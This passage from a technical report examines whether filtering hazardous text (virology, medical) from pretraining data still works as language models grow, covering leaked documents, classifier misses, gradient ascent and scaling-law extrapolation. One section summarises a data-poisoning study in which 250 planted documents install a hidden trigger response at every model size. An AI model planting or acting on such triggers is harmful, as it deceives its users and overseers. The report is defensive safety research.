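Below the threshold, models score near the floor with or without filtering, so a proxy run can't distinguish one filter from another. A larger pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, might show a wide gap. In a still larger pair, the filtered model might learn the subject too. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may be weak evidence of how larger models will perform.

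Measuring loss instead of accuracy may not solve this problem, although it often avoids floor effects. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden change in validation loss. The small models had not partly learned the facts in any way a finer measure could detect.

Their power law also gives a rough estimate of how much protection a filter provides. If a filter catches a random 95 per cent of the documents that state a fact, the fact becomes 20 times rarer, and a model would have to be about 20^(1/1.15), or 13 to 14 times, larger to learn it. A filtered model would therefore need a little over 90 billion parameters to learn a fact that an unfiltered 7B model could only just learn. If the filter misses every document that states a fact, it does nothing to stop a model from learning that fact.

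Such calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Biographies made up at least 10 per cent of the text in most of the experiments, whereas hazardous documents made up 0.0005 per cent in the earlier example of leaks. The difference is about as large for single facts. At a 10 per cent share, each biography appeared roughly once in every 320 million tokens, whereas three leaked documents per fact in a 10-trillion-token corpus means one in every 3.3 trillion tokens. The power law would put the critical size for such a fact at up to about 1.3 trillion parameters, similar to the largest open models. But it describes models trained for long enough that the set of facts they store has settled, and three documents may be too few for a model of any size to learn a fact.

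Repeating text can also raise a fact's frequency above the threshold for learning it. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when 1.28 million biographies made up 20 per cent of its training text. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 720,000 of them and repeated these more often to fill the same share, the model recalled 40 per cent of all the facts in the original set. A hazard filter alone does not make the documents it misses more frequent, but a developer who repeats the remaining biology text will repeat those documents too.

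### A near-constant number of documents

The hidden-trigger experiment by Souly and colleagues seems to contradict Gu and colleagues' result. Whether models learned the response to the trigger depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. The same 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text, while 100 were too few. Models of different sizes also learned the response at similar stages of training. Training the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much clean text changed the results little.

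The knapsack account may explain why a trigger is much easier to learn than a set of biographies. The rule "gibberish follows this phrase" takes little capacity, and it improves the model's predictions for the 400 to 900 random tokens in every planted document. Each biographical fact needs its own capacity and helps predict only a few tokens. The trigger result therefore probably understates how many documents a model needs to learn a subject made up of many separate facts.

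For individual facts, the two findings may be closer than they look. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, and the number of times a model sees a fact equals the fact's frequency multiplied by the number of tokens. At the critical frequency, this comes to

*M*^(−1.15) × *M* = *M*^(−0.15).

A model ten times larger would need about 30 per cent fewer documents. At that rate, the number needed would fall from 250 at 600 million parameters to about 160 at 13 billion. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could have missed a fall of this size.

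Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the number of documents a model needs stays about the same as models grow, and Gu and colleagues' power law allows it to fall slowly. Either is enough for the leak argument, but the results don't support the stronger claim that a frontier model needs only a small fraction of the documents that a small model needs.

### Forgetting between exposures

The number of documents needed also depends on what else the model is learning. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, scattered biographies of 20,000 invented people through web text and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. A model of about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that it saw eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between about 10 and 100 exposures. When they trained the same design on biographies alone, recall at the end of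 training rose most steeply at about two to four exposures, compared with about 32 in web text. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of invented people, but the comparison suggests that ordinary text makes rare facts much harder to learn.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Each time a small model sees a rare example, training shifts its parameters towards the right answer, but training on common text undoes the shift before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common patterns well, after which common text changes those parameters only slightly. The model therefore retains more of what it learned from each rare example, and the next one can build on it.

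Researchers tested this by inserting short artificial puzzles into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they kept the total number of puzzles the same but delivered them in batches of up to 100, and longer gaps between batches led to worse results. When they inserted 100 puzzles every 100 training steps, larger models kept more of what they had learned until the next batch. Updates from ordinary text often pushed a 20-million-parameter model along the direction that mattered for the puzzle, but hardly did so in a 1-billion-parameter model.

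Huang and colleagues distinguish this from sample efficiency. A less efficient model would catch up if it had more text of the same kind, but they argue that a small model may never learn some rare patterns, however long it trains on the same mixture. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model fits this description, since it learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures to each biography. Training a small proxy for longer would therefore not always show what a larger model can learn, but increasing the share of rare text in the mixture might. Huang and colleagues suggest that increasing this share could also be a cheaper way to teach a task than using a larger model.

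Their puzzles were still far more common than leaked facts would be. Even at the lowest frequency, the training data contained one puzzle in roughly every 42 million tokens, or about 5,000 puzzles over a full run. The researchers did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters or models trained well past the compute-optimal point.

Average loss depends mainly on common text, so it can barely change while a model gets noticeably worse at learning rare facts. Lu and Zhang compared 16-bit and 4-bit training. In web text, the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures as the 16-bit models to reach the same recall, but their validation loss was only 2 per cent higher. Loss on hazardous text could hide the same problem if a few well-known facts account for most of that text. A developer could avoid this by grouping test facts by how often they appear in the training data and reporting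 recall for each group. The proxy run should also use the same number format as the target run, or it will give a wrong estimate of how much the target learns from leaks.

### Passages repeated word for word

Model size has a well-established effect on verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a passage exactly. A 2023 study by Carlini and others, cited by Gu and colleagues, found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of both model size and the number of times the passage appears. Tirumala and others found in 2022 that larger models memorise faster and forget more slowly. Biderman and others found it difficult to use a smaller model to predict whether a larger one would memorise a particular passage. Researchers might therefore be able to predict from a proxy run that a larger model will memorise more, without being able to tell which passages it will memorise.

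Verbatim memorisation is probably not the main danger from leaks. Deduplication removes most repeated copies, so a model would have to memorise a hazardous passage after seeing it only once or twice.

### Facts stated in different words

Leaked documents are more likely to state the same fact in different words. The biography experiments come closer to this, but their five sentence templates vary much less than real writing. Gu and colleagues also used Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, with ten paraphrases of each. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture in which these made up 10 per cent of the text.

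The model learned little until the researchers added the key facts in a compact form that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. The share of biographical text stayed the same, but each fact appeared more often. Roughly doubling the frequency of the facts made the model learn four times as many, and tripling it made the model learn 20 times as many. Near the threshold, then, if one filter leaks twice as many documents as another, the model might learn much more than twice as many facts. The experiment also suggests that a model could learn more per token from leaked tables and question lists than from leaked articles. A classifier trained on scientific prose may be more likely to miss these formats.

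The controlled experiments consistently show that larger models can learn rarer facts from the same corpus when the facts appear in varied wording. They do not show how many facts a trillion-parameter model would learn from three or four documents each. The results for BLOOM-176B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest that it would learn some, but those results rely on rough counts.

### Procedures

The evidence on procedures comes from simple calculations. In one of Huang and colleagues' puzzles, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. Another used modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The larger models solved examples they had never seen, so they had learned the rule and not just the training examples.

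Gu and colleagues found thresholds in model size and in the examples' share of the training text for two more tasks, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers. In the second task, the examples made up about 0.01 per cent of the training text, yet a 70-million-parameter model reached 60 per cent accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. A small model can therefore learn a simple rule from a very small share of its text if every example teaches the same rule.

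A laboratory protocol, by contrast, combines a general method, which many documents may describe, with details such as temperatures and waiting times, which only a few may give. Models could learn the general method the way they learned the artificial tasks, with each leaked document adding to what they learned from the others. The details are more like birth dates, because a model cannot work them out from a general rule. When Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy on obscure facts by an average of only 2.3 points. None of these experiments tested whether models of different sizes can reproduce a long procedure after training on a few differently worded accounts of it.

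## Experiments with filters that let some hazardous text through

Four groups have trained models on data from filters that made mistakes, some introduced deliberately and others ordinary classifier errors. These experiments provide more direct evidence than those with invented biographies, which show which rare facts a model can learn but do not involve a filter.

| Study | What the filter got wrong | Parameters |
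|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | labels flipped at random | up to 521 million |
| Rathi and Radford | classifier trained on coarse labels | up to 521 million |
| Roland and colleagues | no labels for half of the text | 400 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | classifier that misses 1% of medical documents | 113 million to 1.03 billion |
| Maiwald and colleagues | most virus families left in | 8 million to 650 million |
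| Maiwald and colleagues | relatives of viral proteins left in | 8 million to 3 billion |

### Labels flipped at random

Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and made it worse by flipping some of its labels at random. A flip either exposes the model to a medical token that the filter had caught or hides a harmless one. If *r* is the share of labels flipped, then

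error rate = 0.11 + 0.78*r*.

The factor is below 1 because some flips correct an existing mistake.

At each error rate, the researchers trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters. The compute slowdown on medical text fell as a power of the error rate, so the first few extra errors reduced it most. With an exponent of −2, chosen for illustration, flipping 5 per cent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to 15 per cent and cuts the slowdown by almost half. Raising the flipped share from 40 to 45 per cent cuts it by only a sixth. A slightly less accurate classifier can therefore give much less protection.

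Rathi and Radford do not conclude from this experiment whether a noisy filter becomes more or less effective as models grow. Their unaltered classifier had an 11 per cent error rate, yet the slowdown from filtering with it kept growing up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is some evidence that a noisy filter can be more effective in larger models.

That slowdown, more than 7,000-fold with token removal, was also much larger than a document filter could achieve if it missed a random 11 per cent of the hazardous text. The ceiling derived earlier would limit such a filter to a slowdown of 1/0.11², or about 83-fold. The difference may arise partly because the error rate also counts harmless tokens hidden by mistake, so the classifier may have missed fewer than 11 per cent of the medical ones. It probably also arises because the tokens around a missed token are usually hidden, and the word "catheter"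 on its own teaches a model much less than a page on how to insert one. Scattered token errors are therefore a poor guide to what a model learns from whole documents that a filter misses.

### Half of the labels missing

Roland and colleagues let whole documents through. They discarded the subject labels for half of the training text and treated that half as general text. The filter removed only the labelled documents on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, so its recall was about 50 per cent. Each subject had about 20 million tokens in the full data, of which 10 million reached the filtered model.

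Averaged over three runs, the unfiltered baseline needed 85 per cent of its training to reach the filtered model's loss on the four subjects. The filtered model's compute ratio was therefore 0.85, a slowdown of only 1.18 times.

Halfway through its training, the baseline had trained on as much text about these subjects as the filtered model did in total. If only the amount of such text mattered, the ratio would be about 0.5. The filtered model did better than that partly because it had trained on twice as much general text by the end, and partly because its final loss includes the drop from lowering the learning rate. A model also usually learns less from a second set of papers on a subject than from the first. Removing half of the text therefore removed much less than half of what the model would have learned.

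The leaked text also improved the model's performance on general text, where its ratio was 0.99, compared with 0.92 for a model filtered with complete labels.

The modular method from the same paper worked much better when labels were missing, reaching 0.60 on the four subjects. It trains the main network and all of the removable modules on unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues suspect that a module which already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers, so deleting the module also removes that knowledge. Shilov and colleagues had reported the same effect in smaller models.

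This experiment used only 400-million-parameter models, so it does not show whether the half of the hazardous text that got through would have mattered more or less in larger models. A recall of 50 per cent is also far lower than a developer would accept.

### Making up for a weak classifier

Rathi and Radford argue that a strict threshold can turn even a bad classifier into a good filter if the model is large enough. Their evidence is the series described earlier, in which stricter thresholds worked better as the models grew. However, they ran that series with their best classifier, so it tests strict thresholds more than weak classifiers. In a separate experiment, they compared six classifiers with F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.89 on web text, each set to remove exactly 20 per cent of tokens. The better classifiers made better filters. Neither experiment varied the threshold of a weak classifier,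 which would test the claim directly.

Glarou and Jaggi used a strict threshold to filter out medical documents with a classifier whose F1 score was only 0.78. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15 per cent of medical documents in the corpus. They instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20 per cent of all tokens, which left only 1 per cent of medical documents. However, 55 per cent of the removed documents were not medical.

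These recall figures depend on labels from a language model. Glarou and Jaggi compared the model's labels with their own hand labels on 300 documents, and the model had an F1 score of 0.89. The true share of missed documents could therefore be well above 1 per cent.

### Real classifiers at several model sizes

*DETER* comes closest to the test that the leak argument requires, because Glarou and Jaggi applied one imperfect document filter at four model sizes. The filter's effect on medical questions showed no clear trend across those sizes. On medical papers, filtering raised the loss by 0.23 at 521 million parameters and 0.21 at 1.03 billion. If the baseline's loss were 2.6 at the smaller size and fell with an exponent of 0.05 (both values are invented), the slowdown would be about fivefold at both sizes.

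Rathi and Radford's document filter became more effective with size, although it probably let more medical text through. According to their token classifier, 37 per cent of the documents in their corpus were more than a tenth medical. The document filter removed only 18 per cent of all documents, so at least 19 per cent were partly medical and were kept. Even so, the slowdown reached about 30 at 1.8 billion parameters. This may not conflict with Glarou and Jaggi's result, because they trained only one model per method at each size and a change of 0.02 in loss could be chance.

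Glarou and Jaggi's models seem to have learned surprisingly little from the medical documents their filter missed. Their figures imply that about 9 per cent of the corpus was medical, so a 1 per cent miss rate let through roughly 2 million medical tokens in the smallest model's training data and 19 million in the largest's. Fine-tuning either model on only about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers brought it level with its unfiltered baseline on such papers. The largest model had already been trained on nearly 200 times as much medical text during pretraining without closing the gap.

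The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning text came from the same source as the test, whereas the missed documents were web pages, probably only marginally medical ones. But it fits the finding that models forget rare material between exposures. Comparing the number of leaked tokens with a fine-tuning budget would greatly overstate the danger from leaks.

Glarou and Jaggi cite Shilov and colleagues for the opposite concern, that loss on the forget domain falls quickly when even a few documents pass the filter. Shilov and colleagues' largest model had 254 million parameters, so that result doesn't establish what happens in much larger models either.

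### Training against the removed text

*DETER* is mainly about a second layer of defence that might also counteract leaks. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents, which changes the parameters so that the model predicts such text worse. They used only the documents the classifier scored as most likely to be medical. About 94 per cent of these were medical, but this set included only half of all medical documents.

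The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered baseline.

| Parameters | Filter alone | Filter and gradient ascent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

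A developer who tested the method only at 113 million parameters would have badly underestimated its benefit, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. The protection is still slight in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is 0.01 per cent of that model's pretraining data.

The effect spread beyond the documents used for gradient ascent. Loss also rose sharply on medical papers and exam questions, so the method might suppress some of what a model learns from documents the filter misses. At 113 million parameters, gradient ascent without a filter made fine-tuning harder, but with a worse trade-off against general performance than gradient ascent combined with filtering. How much the method would suppress in a large model is uncertain. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity to keep the medical knowledge despite the suppression.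 If the classifier overlooks a whole branch of the subject, that branch will be missing from the documents used for gradient ascent.

### Why real misses are worse than random ones

Flipping labels at random spreads a filter's misses evenly over the forget domain, but a real classifier's misses tend to cluster by language, format or phrasing.

The table gives the share of all facts that the filtered model learns in the earlier example of 10,000 facts and a filter with 95 per cent recall. It compares random misses with the extreme case in which the filter misses every document on 5 per cent of the facts and none on the others.

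| Training tokens | Random misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 10 trillion | 58% | 5% |
| 30 trillion | 99% | 5% |

In the largest runs, the model learns more facts in total when the filter's misses are random. But a harmful task needs a complete set of facts, and facts in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same set. If a task requires ten facts, all from the cluster that the filter misses, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens has about a 53 per cent chance of knowing all ten, compared with practically zero under random misses. At 10 trillion tokens, it almost certainly knows all ten, compared with a 0.4 per cent chance under random misses. An average score over the whole forget domain would barely reflect this danger, because the model would still not know 95 per cent of the facts.

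One of Maiwald and colleagues' narrower filters removed only virus families that infect humans. As a filter for all viral proteins, it had a recall of 13 per cent, and its misses were entirely systematic. In a model with 650 million parameters, it worsened predictions mainly for the families it removed and had little effect on the others. It raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102, compared with 0.161 for the broadest filter, which removed 42 times as many proteins. By that average, the narrow filter appears nearly two thirds as effective as the broadest, although the model learned most virus families almost as well as it would have without a filter.

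Leaving in the relatives of viral proteins, however, did help larger models predict the viral proteins that the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues counted any protein whose sequence was at least 30 per cent identical to a viral one over most of its length, so the relatives could be quite distant. Missed text on one branch of a subject may therefore help a model little with another branch, but a model can learn from text that closely resembles what the filter removed. For language models, the equivalent might be a veterinary protocol that shares most of its steps with a dangerous one.

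Even careful labels have gaps of this kind. Maiwald and colleagues had to add three hantaviruses to their list of dangerous pathogens by hand. These viruses cause disease in people, but the database they used has no record of a human host for them. A filter built from that database alone would have missed every protein from these viruses, no matter how low the developer set its threshold. Nine other entries on official lists did not automatically match the standard classification of organisms.

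Lowering a text classifier's threshold may not help with clustered misses either. If the classifier scores hazardous Korean text lower than an ordinary English biology page, any threshold low enough to catch the Korean text would also remove the biology page.

Two results from Rathi and Radford also concern systematic errors. In one, they trained token classifiers on coarse labels, which give every token the label of its whole sentence or document. These labels are wrong in a consistent way. For example, they mark a medical phrase in a history article as harmless. The resulting filters still worked, but slightly worse than the filter trained on token labels, and they scaled worse as the language models grew to 521 million parameters. This is the closest thing to evidence from language models that systematic errors hurt filtering more at larger model sizes, though some of the loss may have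 come from hiding harmless text.

When classifiers were trained on a weaker classifier's labels, token classifiers built on a stronger model did better than their weak teacher, while document classifiers consistently did worse than theirs. A document classifier may therefore be more likely to miss the same text its teacher misses.

A test can also miss a filter's blind spots if both rely on the same labelling method. Rathi and Radford used their filter's labelling method to remove non-medical tokens from their medical test text. If the method misses some kind of medical writing, the filter will tend to let it through and the test will tend to leave it out. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar problem with their test web pages, which their classifier had selected. Both groups also used exam questions, which do not depend on the classifier.

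Random flips are harsher than real errors in one respect, because they expose the model to some of the most explicit text on the subject, which a real classifier would almost never miss. Real misses probably include many borderline passages that teach the model little, but they could also include complete, useful documents in a form that the classifier does not recognise. The number of such documents determines whether real misses do more or less harm than random errors at the same rate, and none of these studies measured it.

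### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet taken a real hazard filter, recorded exactly which documents it misses, and measured its effect across model sizes that extend well beyond 7 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi kept the filter fixed but tested models only up to 1.03 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues knew what their filters left in and tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, but they worked with proteins instead of text.

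To know what a filter misses, researchers need labels that do not come from a classifier. They could choose a harmless but specialised subject and collect documents about it from known sources, as Roland and colleagues did. They could then translate some of the documents into other languages, rewrite others as forum posts or tables, and mix them all into ordinary web text. Finally, they could run a classifier trained on a separate sample and list every document it missed.

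Researchers would train three models at each size: one on all of the text, one on the text the classifier kept, and one on the text with every document on the hazardous subject removed. The difference between the last two models would measure the effect of only the hazardous text that the classifier missed. If that difference grew faster with model size than the difference between the first and third models, small runs would make the classifier look more effective than it is on large models.

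The experiment would be expensive for a university but not for a frontier developer. Training three compute-optimal models of 70 billion parameters would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb for compute, which is less than 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

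## Extrapolating the gap between filtered and unfiltered models

Nobody has compared filtered and unfiltered language models far above 7 billion parameters, so a developer who wants to estimate the gap at frontier scale has to extrapolate from smaller models. The estimate depends heavily on which quantity the developer extrapolates and on the assumptions about unmeasured losses used in fitting the curves.

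### The steps of a forecast

1. Train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of several sizes, and measure every model's loss on the same forget-domain text.
2. Fit a curve to each series. The usual form is *L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute, *E* is the minimum loss that the series would approach with unlimited compute, and α sets how fast it gets there.
3. Read both curves at the target run's compute. The difference is the forecast gap in loss.
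4. Fit another curve that relates loss to test scores, and use it to turn both forecast losses into scores.

For the last step, Magnusson and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

score = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀))).

Here *b* is the score of a model that only guesses, *a* + *b* is the highest possible score, *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises.

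### A worked example

Suppose that both series approach the same minimum. Above that minimum, the unfiltered loss is *x*^(−0.10) and the filtered loss is *x*^(−0.06), where *x* is compute relative to some reference run. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one with compute of only *x*^0.6, so the slowdown is *x*^0.4. (The gaps in the table come from unrounded losses.)

| Relative compute | Unfiltered loss above minimum | Filtered loss above minimum | Gap in loss | Compute slowdown |
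|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.631 | 0.759 | 0.128 | about 6 |
| 10⁶ | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.185 | about 250 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.151 | 10,000 |

The gap in loss peaks when *x* is about 350,000 and then narrows, while the slowdown keeps growing. So whether the gap widens depends on how it is measured, even for the same models. The filtered model also improves throughout. With compute of 10¹⁰, it reaches the loss that the unfiltered model had at 10⁶.

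Now suppose the forget-domain test has four options per question and the percentage score is 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(20(ℓ − 0.33))), where ℓ is the loss above the minimum.

| Relative compute | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| 10⁶ | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| 10¹⁰ | 94% | 83% | 11 points |

A developer whose largest proxy run is at 10² would see no effect from the filter on the test. At 10⁶ the filter would look excellent, and at 10¹⁰ it would look weak, even though the slowdown is 40 times as large as at 10⁶.

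The same curves show how long a filter delays a capability. The unfiltered model passes 50 per cent at a compute of about 28,000 and the filtered model at about 26 million, roughly 900 times more. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, the filter delays the capability by a little over four years. This delay may be more useful to a developer than the gap at one model size, because it indicates when the filtered model will become capable.

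### What real filtered models retained

In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the gap also widened with scale while the filtered models kept improving. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.071 in the filtered models and 0.196 in the unfiltered ones. The filtered models' gain was therefore 36 per cent of the unfiltered models' gain (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60 per cent).

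The gap widened faster on some measures than on others. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, the gap in loss on viral proteins slightly more than doubled. The gap in mutation correlation grew more than sixfold, although the starting value of 0.019 could be due to chance. On a third test, predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other, the gap grew less than twofold, from 1.58 to 2.80 percentage points. Extending these trends to a larger model would give three quite different forecasts.

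Maiwald and colleagues also fitted curves to the loss of their 650-million- and 3-billion-parameter models during training and extended them from 150,000 steps to 500,000. They call the results "indicative only" because the fit ignores the changing learning rate. ESM-2, the published model family whose design they copied, was trained for 500,000 steps and so provides a partial check. At 650 million parameters, ESM-2 had a lower loss on non-viral proteins than their unfiltered model had after 150,000 steps (1.932 against 1.974), as a falling curve would predict, but a slightly higher loss on viral proteins (2.204 against 2.189). Differences between the two training sets may explain this result, but loss on a small domain can evidently depart from its trend when loss on everything else does not.

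For language models, a developer could extrapolate the slowdown to larger runs and use it to estimate how much capability remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford measured a slowdown of about 30 for document filtering at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table extrapolates from that measurement to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, using three invented rates of growth in the slowdown.

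| Growth of slowdown with compute | Slowdown at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Unfiltered run with the same loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| *C*^0.2 | about 500 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| *C*^0.4 | about 8,200 | 6 × 10²² |

The results differ by a factor of almost 300. Even in the last row, the filtered model would match an unfiltered model trained with more than twice the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' 7B baseline. Leaked documents could also stop the slowdown from growing long before a run reached this size.

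### The minimum loss

The worked example assumed that the filtered and unfiltered series approach the same minimum loss, which small runs can rarely test. Suppose the developer has trained filtered models from *x* = 1 to *x* = 1,000, a slightly wider range of compute than Rathi and Radford covered. Over that range, the curves *x*^(−0.06) and 0.2 + 0.8 × *x*^(−0.08) never differ by more than 0.006. That is less than the differences of up to 0.008 that Maiwald and colleagues saw on non-viral proteins, where filtering should have changed little. Yet the two curves lead to opposite conclusions about larger models.

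| Relative compute | Gap in loss if the minimum is shared | Gap in loss if the filtered minimum is 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.185 | 0.214 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.151 | 0.227 |

With a shared minimum, the gap narrows between these two points. With a higher minimum for the filtered series, it is still widening.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this problem in ordinary language models. They fitted curves to several independent samples of 128 runs each, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart when extended, because their estimates of the minimum loss varied widely. Comparing two curves far beyond the data therefore amounts to comparing two poorly estimated minimum losses.

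In a comparison of two transformer designs, the winner depended on whether their fitted curves had to share a minimum. The designs differed in where they placed the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The first design eventually overtook the second when each curve had its own minimum, but the second stayed ahead when the curves had to share one. The researchers preferred the second design, partly because it scaled better near the data, where the fits were most reliable.

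Which of the two curves fits a hazard filter depends partly on which documents the filter misses. If the missed documents are spread over the whole subject, the filtered and unfiltered series could approach the same loss. If the filter catches every document on some facts that a model cannot infer from anything else, the filtered series has a higher minimum loss.

When Rathi and Radford calculated the slowdown, they left out the minimum loss set by the unpredictability of the text itself. This is reasonable within the measured range, but if their straight line on logarithmic axes were extended to a frontier run, it would eventually fall below that minimum.

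### Tuning and the ratio of tokens to parameters

Poorly chosen training settings can distort the curves used for extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that no trend was visible with four randomly chosen configurations per model size, and that an accurate curve required 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer who tunes only the unfiltered baseline and reuses its settings may therefore make the filtered models look worse than they are, especially the smallest ones. The gap would then seem to widen less with model size than it does.

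Errors at the ends of the measured range matter most, because those points largely determine a curve's slope. Developers tend to economise at the top end, where runs cost most, as Roland and colleagues did.

A forecast can also fail because the target run uses a different ratio of tokens to parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, a common formula for loss is

*L* = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−α) + *B* × *D*^(−β).

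If every proxy trains on 20 tokens per parameter, parameter count *N* and token count *D* rise in step, and the fit cannot separate their contributions to the improvement. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the coefficients *A* and *B* become very hard to separate when the exponents α and β are nearly equal, as they often are. The fit then determines only a combination of *A* and *B* well.

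For example, if α and β are both 0.3, then at 20 tokens per parameter, *A* = 1 and *B* = 2 give practically the same losses as *A* = 1.5 and *B* = 0.77. At 600 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss above the minimum is about 25 per cent higher with the second pair than with the first.

In tests with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, Kricheli and colleagues found that experiments without fixed ratios predicted new models' loss better in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. They also checked the designs of 24 published scaling studies, and 13 failed their test for separating the two effects. One of the 13 was *DataDecide*, which used a single ratio.

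Rathi and Radford trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as did Roland and colleagues. Their trends can be extended to other models trained at that ratio, subject to the problem of the minimum. They are little help in predicting the gap for a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which used several hundred tokens per active parameter. A developer planning such a run would need to train filtered and unfiltered proxy models at several ratios, which would also show whether model size or the amount of text is widening the gap.

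### How errors in the two curves combine

Losses can be easy to forecast when the data stays the same. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models trained on particle-physics data, fitted a curve to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It predicted the losses of five later models, trained with up to 113 times as much compute, to within 1 per cent.

The same accuracy gives a much poorer forecast of a filtering gap, because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers. If σ_f and σ_b are the typical errors in the filtered and baseline forecasts, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

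error in the gap = √(σ_f² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_fσ_b).

If the minimum loss is 1.5, the forecasts in the last row of the worked example are 1.600 for the baseline and 1.751 for the filtered model. Errors of 1 per cent would be 0.016 and 0.0175. If these errors are independent, the error in the gap is 0.024, or about 16 per cent of the gap. If their correlation is 0.8, the error in the gap falls to 0.011, or about 7 per cent.

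The slowdown is even more sensitive. If the baseline forecast is exactly right and the filtered loss is off by 0.024, the slowdown could be anywhere from about 3,700 to 25,000, instead of 10,000. How much an error in loss affects the score depends on where the model is on the S-shaped curve. An error of 0.0175 moves the score by about 6 points at the steepest part of the example's curve and hardly at all near the top or bottom.

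Errors common to both series cancel in the gap, so the developer should make the runs as alike as possible, with the same test text, the same initial parameters and, where both models train on a document, the same place for it in the training order. Matching the runs does not remove errors in the two exponents, because the filter itself changes how fast loss falls. Repeating the procedure with different random seeds, and extrapolating the gap each time, would show how much of the forecast is noise. It would not reveal a mistake in the form of the curve, because every repetition would share it.

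### Tests on which small models score at chance

Everything so far concerns loss, but a developer ultimately wants to know what the model can do. Scores at chance show no trend to extrapolate. Rathi and Radford's medical questions gave a usable signal only at 1.8 billion parameters, and only after the researchers switched from ordinary web text to educational pages. With only one usable size, a developer could not fit an accuracy curve to either series.

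Filtering makes the floor effect worse because a successful filter pushes scores towards chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy to fit. That rule would exclude all four of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered 7B models from a forecast based on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, leaving only the baseline.

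Loss on the correct answers is the usual substitute for accuracy. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that this loss followed a smooth curve even for a model that never beat chance on a set of hard science questions. But a smooth loss curve does not show when the score will start to rise. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes earlier evidence that accuracy can stay at chance until loss falls to a certain level. In the worked example, the filtered model's score rises by less than 8 points while its compute grows to 10⁶, then by about 50 over the next four orders of magnitude, and the flat part of the curve does not show where the rise will begin.

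A promising way round this is to make the test easier in a controlled way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of the worked solution to each problem, or let a stronger model influence their choice of words. Scores rose smoothly with more help, much as they do with larger models. The paper fitted one curve to model size and the amount of help, then used it to predict the score of a larger model with no help.

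Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast based on hints was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9 per cent, while a standard forecast missed by 13. Across several model families and tests, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. They mention anticipating dangerous capabilities as a possible use.

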